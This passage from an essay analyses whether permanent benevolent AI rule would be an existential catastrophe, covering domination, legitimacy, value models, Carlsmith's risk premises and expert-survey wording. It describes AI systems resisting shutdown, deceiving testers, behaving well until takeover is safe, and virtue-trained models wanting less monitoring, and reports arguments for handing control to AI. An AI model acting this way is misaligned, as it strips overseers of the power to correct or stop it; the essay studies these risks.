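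Neither example is quite like the base case. Luck's AI protects outsiders from humans, whereas the AI in the base case also decides matters that affect only humans. For Pettit, imposing your own view of someone's interests on them, even for their own good, is a prime example of domination. Children grow up and take charge of their lives, which a society under permanent AI rule never would. God, if there is one, has always had power over us, while an AI would take away self-government that people have now. Still, the alien example shows that domination can be worth accepting. Luck claims no more than this, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

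Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply directly in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* that the idea of a superintelligent AI "rightly" dominating us is highly problematic even if we understand how it works, and more so if we don't. The base case assumes the AI's aims are good, so our not understanding it doesn't make the future any worse, but it might mean the AI has no right to rule.

### Good decisions and the right to make them

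Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a much more modest arrangement than the base case, in which a superintelligent AI has a limited job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Humans can legally suspend or dissolve its role and must renew it periodically. Rost assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job. He judges the arrangement by six standards, including legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, and finds structural failures on four. He thinks better institutions might fix two of these, by keeping the AI within its limits and making the system more resilient. The other two, domination and the lack of reasons that citizens can understand, would require new political theory.

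Legal powers aren't enough to prevent domination. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate, and occasionally do, but a right to overrule a superintelligent AI gives people little protection if they can't exercise it. Rost therefore thinks that even a perfectly benevolent AI would dominate people who lacked effective control over it. He also cautions that Pettit developed his account for parties with roughly comparable minds, and that it isn't clear what it would mean to contest the decisions of something vastly more capable. The same caution applies to Sparrow.

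John Rawls holds that political power is legitimate only if its justification is accessible to all citizens. Rost distinguishes an AI whose reasoning we can't yet inspect, which is an engineering problem, from one whose reasoning no human could follow even with full access. Only the second necessarily fails Rawls's test. David Estlund argues that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to be in charge. For example, a doctor may know what a patient should eat without having the right to enforce the diet.

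Joseph Raz's standard is easier to meet. In his view, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People must be able to judge the authority's record, but they don't need to understand its reasoning. The AI in the base case has an excellent record, but it could influence the measures people use to judge it, and they might not be able to tell how things would have gone without it.

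We can't tell how bad a future is just from knowing that its rulers lack legitimacy. A country may be a very good place to live even though its king has no right to the throne. Its people have a legitimate complaint, and might be justified in removing him, but it doesn't follow that their lives have lost most of their value.

It may also be hard to build an AI that is good and also lets people overrule it. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained language models on different sets of written principles. One set described a virtuous agent, roughly in Aristotle's sense, with its own projects and sense of dignity. Another described a subordinate agent that takes its goals from humans. As the virtue training increased, the models endorsed and displayed more traits such as wanting greater capabilities, wanting less monitoring and refusing to back down. The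 subordinate models showed the fewest of these traits but were the easiest to misuse, for example to spread misinformation.

This supports Sparrow's view that an AI's freedom is in tension with ours. But the traits count as signs of existential risk because a very powerful AI that had them might escape human control. Measuring them doesn't show how well people would live under a virtuous AI that did escape.

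### How much would self-government have to be worth?

Domination can be bad without outweighing the benefits of AI rule or being as bad as extinction. Sparrow makes a good case that it is bad. To show that people should refuse a friendly AI, he would also have to show that the benefits don't make up for the domination. Under a value-based definition, benevolent AI rule would be an existential catastrophe only if losing self-government were comparable to extinction.

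Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger writing as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that the benefits of AI rule would outweigh the disenfranchisement of humans. The essay suggests that voting may be valuable only because it leads to better decisions. We don't let children vote, and we don't ask people who know nothing about cancer to choose cancer treatments. Most future minds may also be digital, and humans might neglect them badly. If so, handing decisions to AIs that took digital minds seriously could benefit billions of beings for every human who lost a say.

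This argument works better for the essay's own proposal than for the base case. Bentham's Bulldog favours giving digital minds political rights as one way of handing over power, so that they would share in governing. Under a single all-powerful AI, digital minds would be as powerless as humans. If domination is bad for every mind subject to it, adding billions of minds multiplies the harm as well as the benefit.

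We can use the earlier scale, where extinction is worth 0 and the best possible future 100, to estimate how much weight self-government would need for its loss alone to count as an existential catastrophe. Humanity's starting prospects are worth 38, and a takeover is an existential catastrophe if it leaves less than half of that, or 19. Suppose the AI delivers everything in the best possible future except self-government, which makes up a share *w* of that future's value. The AI's future is then worth 100(1 − *w*).

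Losing self-government is bad if *w* is above 0. AI rule is worse overall than taking our chances only if 100(1 − *w*) is less than 38, so *w* must exceed 0.62. AI rule is an existential catastrophe only if 100(1 − *w*) is less than 19, so *w* must exceed 0.81. If a catastrophe requires the loss of 90 per cent of expected value, *w* must exceed 0.962. The loss would be as bad as extinction only if *w* were 1.

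The table gives the results for the earlier hopeful and desperate starting points too, with the threshold still at half of expected value.

| Expected value before the takeover | AI rule is worse overall if *w* exceeds | AI rule is an existential catastrophe if *w* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Sparrow's concession that we might sometimes agree to become pets makes good sense in the bottom row, where people would otherwise almost certainly die. In the top row, someone who cared moderately about self-government could reasonably reject a perfect ruler, but they would have to care far more to call that ruler's arrival a catastrophe.

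A weight of 0.81 is extremely high. Anyone who gave self-government more than that would prefer a one-in-five chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed future that was just as good in every other way but ruled by an AI. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* mentions autonomy alongside health and wealth as goods that people with very different worldviews agree on. If self-government is one good among several, it is hard to see why everything else, including love, knowledge and freedom from pain, should make up less than a fifth of the total value.

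However, the calculation is slightly biased towards AI rule. If self-government has great value, futures in which humans stay in charge must include that value too. Suppose the original human-run futures, worth 80 and 20, were scored only on how well they went in other respects, and that humans fully govern themselves in both. Humanity has a 70 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy self-government, so expected value before the takeover becomes 70*w* + 38(1 − *w*), or 38 + 32*w*. AI rule is then worse overall if *w* exceeds about 0.47 and an existential catastrophe if it exceeds about 0.70, which is still a very high weight for one good among several.

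If the ruler were mediocre, a smaller *w* would be enough for the loss of self-government to make its rule a catastrophe. If an AI delivered only a quarter of the other good things, its future would be worth 25(1 − *w*). With the original threshold of 19, its rule would be a catastrophe only if *w* exceeded 0.24.

### If no life is good without it

Someone might object that self-government is what makes goods like health and friendship worth having, so it shouldn't be on a list with them. In that case, we should multiply the value of a future's other goods by a factor for self-government, instead of adding the two. The factor is 1 when people have self-government and 0 when they don't, so the AI's future is worth 100 × 0 = 0, however happy everyone is. The takeover then destroys all 38 points of expected value and is an existential catastrophe at any threshold.

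Theories of what makes a life go well give some support for this. Del Pinal and colleagues draw on Aristotle, Rawls and others for general conditions under which rational agents flourish, including freedom to pursue their own projects and protection from arbitrary interference and unjustified control. People in the base case have the freedom, but on Pettit's account they lack the protection. But Del Pinal and colleagues claim only that these conditions apply to most ways of flourishing, which isn't enough to show that a life without them is worth nothing.

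The multiplying view also has very implausible implications about the past. For most of history, most people lived under kings and landlords they had no realistic way of removing. If a life can have value only under self-government, then their marriages, jokes and discoveries had no value, which hardly anyone believes.

A more moderate version is that life without self-government can be worth living but can't be really good. Suppose such a life can have at most a tenth of the value it would otherwise have had. The AI's future is then worth 10, so its rule is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a loss of half of expected value, but not if it is a loss of 90 per cent. If the limit is a quarter instead, the AI's future is worth 25, which is worse than the starting point but not a catastrophe at either threshold. The moderate version therefore depends on a number that is as hard to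 justify as *w*.

### Running one's own life and running civilisation

The claim that no life is good without self-government sounds most convincing when applied to a person's own life. If someone else chose your job, your spouse and your opinions, you could reasonably doubt whether the life was yours. But in the base case, people still make these choices for themselves. They lose collective self-rule, the power to decide the course of civilisation together.

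One commenter on the essay at Forethought thinks people might have freer lives under a benevolent emperor than they do today, since most people already have no real political power. Another points out that in a very large democracy each person's influence on the government is close to zero, and suggests that democracy's main advantage over dictatorship may then be that it governs better. If so, an AI that governed better still would leave ordinary people with little to regret. Collective self-rule also doesn't guarantee individual freedom. A world parliament elected by everyone could dictate what people ate and whom they married, and many people would probably prefer the AI to that.

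Pettit's account doesn't separate individual freedom from collective self-rule so cleanly. The AI in the base case lets people run their own lives, but it could stop at any time and they would have no remedy. So it dominates them even though it doesn't interfere in their private choices. To be free in Pettit's sense even in private life, they would need limits on the AI that they could enforce, and then it would no longer have final power. Sparrow can therefore say that benevolent AI rule ends individual freedom as well as collective self-rule. People who think individual freedom mostly means actually making your own choices will disagree.

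People could also lose individual freedom by getting out of the habit of deciding for themselves. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* warns that by relying on AI as a moral guide, we might sacrifice our autonomy, "an important part of what makes us human". In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) says his design, if followed, should rule out interference by third parties, such as using the advisers to manipulate their users. That would not be enough in the base case, because the AI that runs civilisation could manipulate people itself.

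It can be hard to tell whether a society still governs itself. *Types of Handoff to AIs* compares an AI that humans trust with their decisions to a Grand Vizier who manages a kingdom for a child king. The king's word is still law, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. If the king could dismiss the vizier when he grew up, he would still have some power in reserve. If dismissal were legal but could never succeed, his authority would be a formality. A Forethought podcast similarly discusses whether humans should be able to take power back from AI or should "tie ourselves to the mast". In the base case, humans cannot take power back, either because they gave up that ability or because the AI removed it.

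How much collective self-rule could matter depends on whether it is good for each person separately or is a single achievement of humanity as a whole. If it makes each life better by the same proportion, *w* stays the same at any population size. But each person's share in running civilisation shrinks as the population grows, so the benefit to each person would probably shrink too. If it is a single achievement, its value might be fixed, say at that of ten billion happy lives. It would then make up half of the total value in a future with ten billion such lives, but about one part in 10⁴² if value adds up across lives and the future contains Bostrom's 10⁵² of them.

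Rost also discusses the view that communities should govern themselves in matters that mainly affect them, even if someone else would govern them better. A benevolent AI could leave towns and countries to run most of their own affairs, though only as long as it chose to. People would still have no say in the largest decisions, such as how far to settle beyond Earth, but very few people have much say in those today.

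## How good a warning sign is loss of control?

Someone who cares only about value might still treat loss of control as a warning sign, much as a driver treats a car's oil light. Even if self-government has no value in itself, losing it could be a sign that humanity is about to lose things of great value. How good a sign it is depends on how often the future goes badly once humans have lost control, compared with how often it goes badly while they are still in control.

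### Carlsmith's last step

Carlsmith's 2021 argument is useful here because he gives one probability for humanity losing control and another for this being a catastrophe. His argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and political strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what power over people would let them do. The table shows his six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes the premises above it are true.

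| Premise | Probability | This and all earlier premises |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek power in unintended ways | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
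| This permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By these figures, the chance of permanent disempowerment is 5.4 per cent and that of existential catastrophe is 5.1 per cent. Counting lost value instead of lost control lowers the estimate by only about a quarter of a percentage point, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the other premises. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also says his best guess moves between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. In a shorter version of the argument, he merges disempowerment and catastrophe into a single premise.

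These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent in 2022. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written in late 2025 as he moved from the grant-maker to the AI company, he gave a "double-digit" chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future. He added that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The newer figure is for the overall loss, so we can't infer from it whether he would still put the last step at 95 per cent.

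Carlsmith's 95 per cent applies only to futures in which his first five premises are true, so it is not the chance of catastrophe if AI takes over in any way. In those futures, AI systems have sought power that nobody meant them to have, because something is wrong with their objectives, and they have done about six times as much damage as Hurricane Katrina. A benevolent AI ruler would rarely meet these conditions, so the figure is no guide to what happens under benevolent AI. Carlsmith also says that he hasn't thought very much about the final premise, which the figure is for.

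*Beyond Catastrophe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Carlsmith for concentrating on failure and neglecting the lasting good that advanced AI might do. It is right about the omission, but Carlsmith set out to examine one worry and says so. The omission matters more for people who borrow his numbers, since they can't use them to estimate how often AI rule in general would go badly.

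In a later essay on the alignment problem, Carlsmith defines loss of control more narrowly, as "rogue" AI systems becoming the dominant actors on the planet. An AI has gone rogue if it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for example by resisting shutdown or deceiving the people who test it. Handing power to an AI voluntarily doesn't count. He expects typical cases to be flagrant, with violence, threats or gross manipulation. Loss of control in this sense is a very strong sign of lost value, but largely because it is defined by behaviour we would expect from AI with bad aims. Loss of control in the broader sense, which includes gentle and voluntary routes to AI rule, must be a weaker sign.

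Giving AI systems power voluntarily isn't safe either, because it makes it easier for them to go rogue later. Carlsmith points out that an AI can more easily sabotage a laboratory's computer security if it already does most of the security work, or coerce people if it already runs the police. At the extreme, people might hand over control of every company, court and army before the AI systems showed any sign of turning on them.

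### Why lost control tends to mean lost value

The most obvious reason to expect a bad future is that people couldn't verify the AI's benevolence before it took power. Good behaviour would be weak evidence because, as Carlsmith explains, an AI with long-term goals might behave well long after its release if seizing power wasn't yet worth the risk of being caught. Suppose that half of the AI systems people might put in charge are benevolent, and that these always pass a test of good conduct. If nine-tenths of the others also pass, by pretending, then about 53 per cent of the systems that pass are benevolent, barely more than the 50 per cent before the test.

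Even people living under the AI might not find out for a long time whether it is benevolent. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a superintelligent AI that makes the future almost worthless but conserves humans, much as we have conserved giant pandas. People in a comfortable reserve could easily mistake such an AI for a benevolent one if they saw little of what it did elsewhere. The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe, however well the AI looks after the humans, because the future is almost worthless.

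A truly benevolent AI might also change, by rewriting parts of itself or building successors that understood its aims slightly differently. *What is existential security?*, a commentary on Ord's book, makes the general point that even a very low yearly risk practically guarantees catastrophe eventually if it never falls. If the AI's values had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of going permanently wrong, the chance of their lasting 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000. Human governments go wrong much more often than that, but people have usually been able to get rid of them eventually.

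Research on lock-in suggests that an AI could prevent this kind of drift. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how long a regime could last with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a human can. Past regimes have changed partly because rulers died, their successors had other ideas, and officials stopped cooperating. AI systems needn't age or die. They could keep many copies of a detailed description of the regime's aims and compare them to stop errors from building up. They could also consult earlier versions of themselves about what the aims meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it could fend off outside threats.

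The base case fits this research closely. According to *What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions, Riedel had already described values as locked in when a single AGI with stable values is at the top of the world order. The idea used to have less support. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a Cold Takes blog post, a proponent of lock-in called his own earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* is much more thorough, but it is still a prediction about institutions that nobody has built.

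If the prediction is right, errors in an AI's aims become a greater worry than before, and drift a smaller one. An AI that could keep its aims intact for a million years would also keep the mistakes in them, and could lock people into one of Ord's desired dystopias. The ideal ruler would change its aims only in response to good arguments, but that is much harder to design than a ruler that always changes its aims or one that never does.

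Ord's answer to the risk of moral error is to avoid settling the future too early. He proposes that humanity first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". It would then enter the Long Reflection, a period in which people work out which futures would be best, and only afterwards set about achieving its potential. The order matters because people can reverse a mistaken conclusion much more easily during the reflection than after they have rebuilt civilisation around it.

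An AI that took power and immediately put today's values into practice would skip the Long Reflection. But a ruling AI might instead make the reflection possible, by preventing wars and pandemics while people argued for as many centuries as they needed. In some ways, this would be safer than any arrangement humans could make themselves. But people would be relying on the AI to accept their conclusions, even if they concluded that it should give up power.

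People who permanently lose control also lose the ability to respond when things go wrong. Carlsmith expects AI failures to set off what he calls corrective feedback loops, in which companies withdraw products, governments pass laws and countries reach agreements. As some evidence that people can do this, he notes that high-profile accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power (perhaps unwisely), and that societies have refrained from cloning humans despite possible demand.

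His probabilities show roughly how valuable this ability is. He thinks there is a 13.5 per cent chance that power-seeking AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage, but only a 5.4 per cent chance that it goes on to disempower nearly everyone. The gap of about 8 points covers cases where things go badly wrong but humanity stays in charge, partly because people may contain the problem in time. Under permanent AI rule, people would have no such chance unless the AI gave it to them. Someone who cares only about value should therefore want humans to keep control for as long as AI systems are likely to make serious mistakes.

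### Disasters with humans in charge

Humans can ruin the future while still in control, since they may decide to build a dangerous AI. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith gives the example of two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country gets there first and 60 per cent if the rival does, but only 10 per cent if both hold back. Racing therefore adds at least 40 percentage points to the risk. Because humans decide to race while they are still in control, the resulting disaster can't be blamed entirely on lost control.

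Keeping AI out of power can also give a few people too much power. Carlsmith supports trying to slow AI down when safety requires it, but one of his main worries is that many international schemes for doing so would centralise AI development. *The Enlightened Absolutists* separates the danger of an AI becoming a dictator from the danger of a government using AI to become one. A state could watch and predict its citizens so well that opposition became impossible. We could detect this by checking whether most people still had a say, but not by checking only whether AI systems disobeyed.

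*Unconditional Corrigibility Is Dangerous*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this further. A "corrigible" AI lets people correct it or shut it down. The usual argument for corrigibility is that people can vote out a bad government but can't recover from a bad AI ruler. The post argues that once an AI is powerful enough, whoever controls it is effectively a dictator, so the choice is between an aligned AI and a human dictator with AI tools. On this view, control is only a means to human flourishing, and there is no reason to keep it once something else works better.

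This is a good reply to people who assume that human control would always mean democracy, but it compares an AI known to be good with a human who probably isn't. It would be fairer to compare an AI whose aims nobody has been able to verify with a human government that might be decent, mediocre or tyrannical. Many people might also be able to share control of a powerful AI, which would be difficult but surely no harder than making the AI reliably benevolent.

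A good AI ruler might also be better than people at correcting errors. To correct an error, a society has to notice it, agree on what to do and do it, and human societies often fail at each of these steps. Slavery lasted for thousands of years even though humans could have abolished it at any time. An AI could try a new law in one city, measure the effects and repeal it within a week if it did harm.

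However, this advantage mostly applies to errors about means. If the AI were wrong about what to aim for, such as whether digital minds matter, careful measurement would only make it better at pursuing the wrong goal. It would notice this error only if it also wanted to check whether its aims were right. Humans have moral blind spots too, but eight billion people don't all have the same ones. A small group that sees an injustice can eventually persuade everyone else, if someone it persuades has the power to act. Human control is therefore most valuable as protection against mistaken aims, which are also the hardest mistakes for a locked-in ruler to see.

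### Four outcomes

Suppose that this century has only four possible outcomes, with invented probabilities. A misaligned AI takeover that leaves the future nearly worthless has a 10 per cent chance. Benevolent AI rule, in which the future goes very well, has a 15 per cent chance. Ruin under human control has a 10 per cent chance. In that outcome, people survive and could still change course but waste almost everything, perhaps by never recognising some enormous injustice. The remaining 65 per cent covers futures in which humans keep control and use it reasonably well.

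| Outcome | Probability | Catastrophe by lost control? | Catastrophe by lost value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Benevolent AI rule | 15% | Yes | No |
| Ruin under human control | 10% | No | Yes |
| None of these | 65% | No | No |
| **Total risk** | | **25%** | **20%** |

Only the misaligned takeover, with a probability of 10 per cent, counts as a catastrophe under both definitions. Outcomes with a combined probability of 25 per cent count as catastrophes under only one. The totals of 25 and 20 per cent are fairly close, but this doesn't show that the definitions measure almost the same thing. If benevolent AI rule had a probability of 10 per cent instead of 15, with the difference going to the good human futures, both totals would be 20 per cent, and the misaligned takeover would still make up only half of each.

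In this example, loss of control is a warning sign, but not a very good one. The chance of a catastrophe by lost value is 10 out of 25, or 40 per cent, if humans lose control, and 10 out of 75, or about 13 per cent, if they keep it. Losing control therefore triples the danger, but most futures in which humans lose control are good, and half of all the catastrophes happen in futures where they keep it.

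The result depends on what the ruin under human control looks like. If people wiped themselves out in a war, they would also lose all power over the future, so a control-based definition would probably count that too. Its total would then rise to 35 per cent. Every catastrophe under the value-based definition would involve loss of control, but loss of control would still be a false alarm in the case of benevolent AI rule.

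Judging policies by the risk of lost control instead of the risk of lost value can change which one looks best. A permanent ban on any AI capable of taking over would cut the risk of lost control from 25 per cent to zero. If good and bad human-run futures stayed in the same proportions, the risk of lost value would fall only from 20 to about 13 per cent, because people could still ruin things by themselves. A technical breakthrough that turned every misaligned takeover into a good human-run future would cut the risk of lost control only to 15 per cent, but the risk of lost value to 10. Someone using control purely as a stand-in for value would choose the ban, although the breakthrough is better by their own standards.

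### What would change its reliability

The 40 per cent figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that benevolent AI rule is more likely than a misaligned takeover. If benevolent rule had a probability of 1 per cent, with the other 14 points going to the good human futures, 10 out of every 11 losses of control would be catastrophes. The share would reach 95 per cent, the figure Carlsmith gives for misaligned systems, if the probability of benevolent rule fell to about half of 1 per cent. So people who disagree about how good a warning sign loss of control is may be disagreeing about how hard it is to build a benevolent AI.

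How the AI came to power is also evidence about its aims. A kind AI might conceivably lie or use force to take over, but an AI with bad aims has much more need to, because people who understood those aims would refuse to give it control. Losing control through deception is therefore a worse sign than losing it after an open debate. The sign would be worse still if the AI's aims were fixed from the start, since nothing it learned later could correct them.

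Loss of control would matter less as a warning sign if researchers could reliably read an AI's aims from its inner workings, because people could then check directly whether those aims were good. It would also be a weaker sign if there were strong evidence that humans were about to misuse AI badly, because keeping control would then be less reassuring.

As a warning sign, permanent loss of control also comes too late for anyone to act on it. Earlier, partial losses are more useful, such as an AI that resists being switched off or a government that can no longer function without its AI systems. People could also give an AI limited authority for a fixed term and watch how it governed. This trial would reveal incompetence fairly quickly, but an AI with bad long-term aims would have a strong reason to govern well until the trial ended.

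## What are experts asked when they are asked about disempowerment?

Researchers have asked experts about AI catastrophe in four main ways. Some questions are about whether humans will lose control, some about whether the future will lose most of its value, and some about how many people will die. Others, including the best-known question in the field, combine these. The wording matters a great deal for a respondent who expects benevolent AI rule, but little for one who thinks AI will either kill everyone or leave humans in charge.

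Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that AI kills everyone this century. She sees a 6 per cent chance that people survive under permanent AI rule but nearly everything of value is destroyed, and a 20 per cent chance that permanent AI rule goes very well. In the remaining 70 per cent, humans stay in charge and do well. Her views are definite, but she could correctly put AI risk anywhere from 4 to 30 per cent, depending on what she is asked.

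### "Similarly permanent and severe"

The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 149 people who answered in 2022 gave a median of 5 per cent and an average of 15.7 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1,321 answers in 2023 had the same median and an average of 16.2 per cent.

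The newest figures come from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but published only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the median for the same question was 10 per cent and the average 18.3 per cent. Answers varied widely. Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* puts the 25th percentile at 1 per cent and the 75th at 25 per cent.

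The word "similarly" sets a high standard because it applies to both "permanent" and "severe". A decade of AI rule that people could end would not be as permanent as extinction. Benevolent AI rule is assumed here to be permanent, so whether it counts depends on "severe", which has two natural readings.

Severity could mean the amount of power lost. Extinct people have no power, so similarly severe disempowerment would mean that humanity has lost all or nearly all of its power. Our researcher should then include benevolent AI rule and answer 30 per cent. Severity could also mean how bad the loss is. An outcome in which people flourish is not nearly as bad as extinction, so she should then leave it out and answer 10 per cent. Her forecast of what will happen is the same in both cases.

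The phrase "of the human species" slightly favours the control-based reading because it suggests that the question is about humanity's collective power, which people lose in the base case even though they still run their own lives. But a respondent could argue that people who choose their own work, friends and beliefs have not suffered a severe loss of power. The phrase also makes human dictatorship harder to classify. If one family used AI to rule the world forever, nearly all humans would be powerless, but some members of the species would have more power than anyone has ever had.

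Journalists have paraphrased the question in ways that change the answer. Portfolio says it covers a loss of power that can be considered a catastrophe on a similar scale to extinction, which is the value-based reading. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the same survey, refers to a permanent and serious "weakening" of humanity. People under benevolent AI rule might be healthier and more capable than ever, so it would be odd to call them weakened. Hanania writes "extreme disempowerment", which is closer to the control-based reading because it suggests an amount of power. These writers were only summarising the question, but their versions show how easily careful people can read it differently.

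The ambiguity matters less to people who think benevolent AI rule is very unlikely. Someone who gave it a probability of 1 per cent would give nearly the same answer on both readings. A commenter on Hanania's article expects that either we will die or not much will change, and sees few scenarios in which "a merciful machine god" helps us all. The survey results don't show how many respondents consider benevolent AI rule very unlikely.

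### Do respondents notice the difference?

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey explains that the organisers asked test respondents to say aloud what they thought the questions meant and how they were working out their answers. This is a good method because it can reveal misunderstandings that statistical analysis would not. For "disempowerment", the useful test would be to ask people whether they had counted a future in which AI rules for ever and everyone does well.

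Many respondents may never have considered such a future. AI Impacts asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and only 10.3 per cent chose the highest option, for those with a particular interest in the subject. Those who had thought about it only a little, or very little, still gave a median of 5 per cent in 2023, the same as everyone else. This is evidence that a few worried specialists didn't produce the result. But specialists and newcomers may have understood the question differently, because two groups can reach the same number by counting different outcomes.

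Respondents also treat some nearly equivalent questions very differently. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation, better and more cheaply than humans. Respondents gave an even chance of this by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Portfolio reports that the dates in the December 2024 survey were 2042 and 2098. An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so people applying the definitions carefully would probably not give answers more than fifty years apart. They probably did not apply the definition of disempowerment much more carefully.

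Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a related complaint from some AI researchers, who objected to how the 2023 survey framed its questions and to its funding links with effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. AI Impacts points out that it asks similar questions in several forms to check whether the framing matters. The framing does seem to matter for the disempowerment question, though in a surprising way.

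### A narrower question with higher answers

AI Impacts asks some respondents a narrower question: how likely is it that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will lead to extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? This question received a higher answer than the general one in both years for which Grace and colleagues give results. It should have received an equal or lower answer, because the general question also covers other routes to the same outcome, such as people deliberately using AI to kill everyone.

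| Cause named in the question | Median, 2022 | Average, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Average, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have had roughly the same opinions. In 2023, the first two averages differed by 3.2 percentage points. Given the spread of answers that Grace and colleagues report, that is about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce between samples this large), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap in the medians exaggerates the difference in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers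 and a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10.

The simplest explanation is that people can imagine a disaster more easily when they are told how it might happen. A respondent who reads only about "AI advances" might think of better search engines, while one who reads about uncontrollable AI already has a disaster scenario in mind. If so, we learn very little from the result about what respondents mean by disempowerment.

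Alternatively, some respondents may regard being unable to control advanced AI as disempowerment in itself. For them, the question would be close to asking whether humans will be able to control AI, and they would probably count benevolent AI rule as disempowerment. AI Impacts could test this by asking only about extinction, with and without mentioning loss of control. If mentioning it still raised the answers, the meaning of "disempowerment" couldn't be the reason.

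Under the narrower version, the answer also depends on how a benevolent AI came to power. If the AI took over uninvited, human inability to control it clearly caused the loss of power. If people voted for permanent AI rule while they could still control the AI, they gave up power by choice. Our researcher might reasonably count only the uninvited takeovers, and only if she measures severity by how much power people lost.

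### Asking about value

AI Impacts also asks how good or bad the outcome will be. Respondents assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100 per cent among five long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Our researcher should put her 20 per cent for benevolent AI rule under one of the good options, because the question doesn't mention power.

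AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that respondents in 2022 gave, on average, a 24 per cent chance to extremely good outcomes, 26 per cent to on-balance-good ones, 18 per cent to neutral ones, 17 per cent to on-balance-bad ones and 14 per cent to extremely bad ones. In 2023 the average for extremely bad outcomes fell to 9 per cent, with a median of 5 per cent.

These answers still don't show whether respondents expect an existential catastrophe under a value-based definition such as Greaves's. The stay-at-home AI would have a good effect on humanity by most people's standards, but might destroy most of the future's expected value. An AI that treated people kindly and digital minds cruelly would raise a similar problem, since the question is only about the effect on humanity. A respondent could therefore expect a value-based existential catastrophe and still choose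 "on balance good".

However, researchers can use the question to look for people who expect benign disempowerment. If extinction and similarly severe disempowerment are always extremely bad, people should give extremely bad outcomes at least as high a probability as they give to extinction or disempowerment. In 2023, though, the average was 9 per cent for extremely bad outcomes and 16.2 per cent for extinction or disempowerment. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a LessWrong post, suggested that apparently inconsistent answers would make sense if some people thought severe disempowerment was good. The commenter then realised that they had been comparing the wrong questions, but the idea is worth testing.

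The averages offer little support for the idea that the gap between the two answers reflects hope about living under AI rule. The gap was less than 2 percentage points in 2022 (14 per cent against 15.7) and more than 7 in 2023. Researchers probably didn't become several times more hopeful in a single year, especially as their median answer to the disempowerment question didn't change. Having to divide 100 per cent among five options may also encourage people to spread their answers out. Grace and colleagues suggest that, because the two questions got similar answers, most "extremely bad" outcomes would be extinction or severe disempowerment. That is plausible, but it doesn't imply that most cases of extinction or severe disempowerment would be "extremely bad".

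Individual answers would be a better test, because nearly everyone answered both the question about effects and one version of the question about disempowerment. A respondent might give disempowerment within 100 years a 20 per cent chance, but all bad effects combined only 5 per cent. Unless they answered carelessly, they must think that most of that disempowerment would be neutral or good. Many such answers would be direct evidence that respondents use "disempowerment" in a control-based sense.

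### Lost value and lost potential

Rob Bensinger used explicitly value-based wording in a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI issues. His first question, which he published in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* before reporting the results, was how likely it is that too little technical research on AI safety will leave the future's value "drastically less than it could have been". He sent the survey to about 117 people, and 44 responded, according to *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021).

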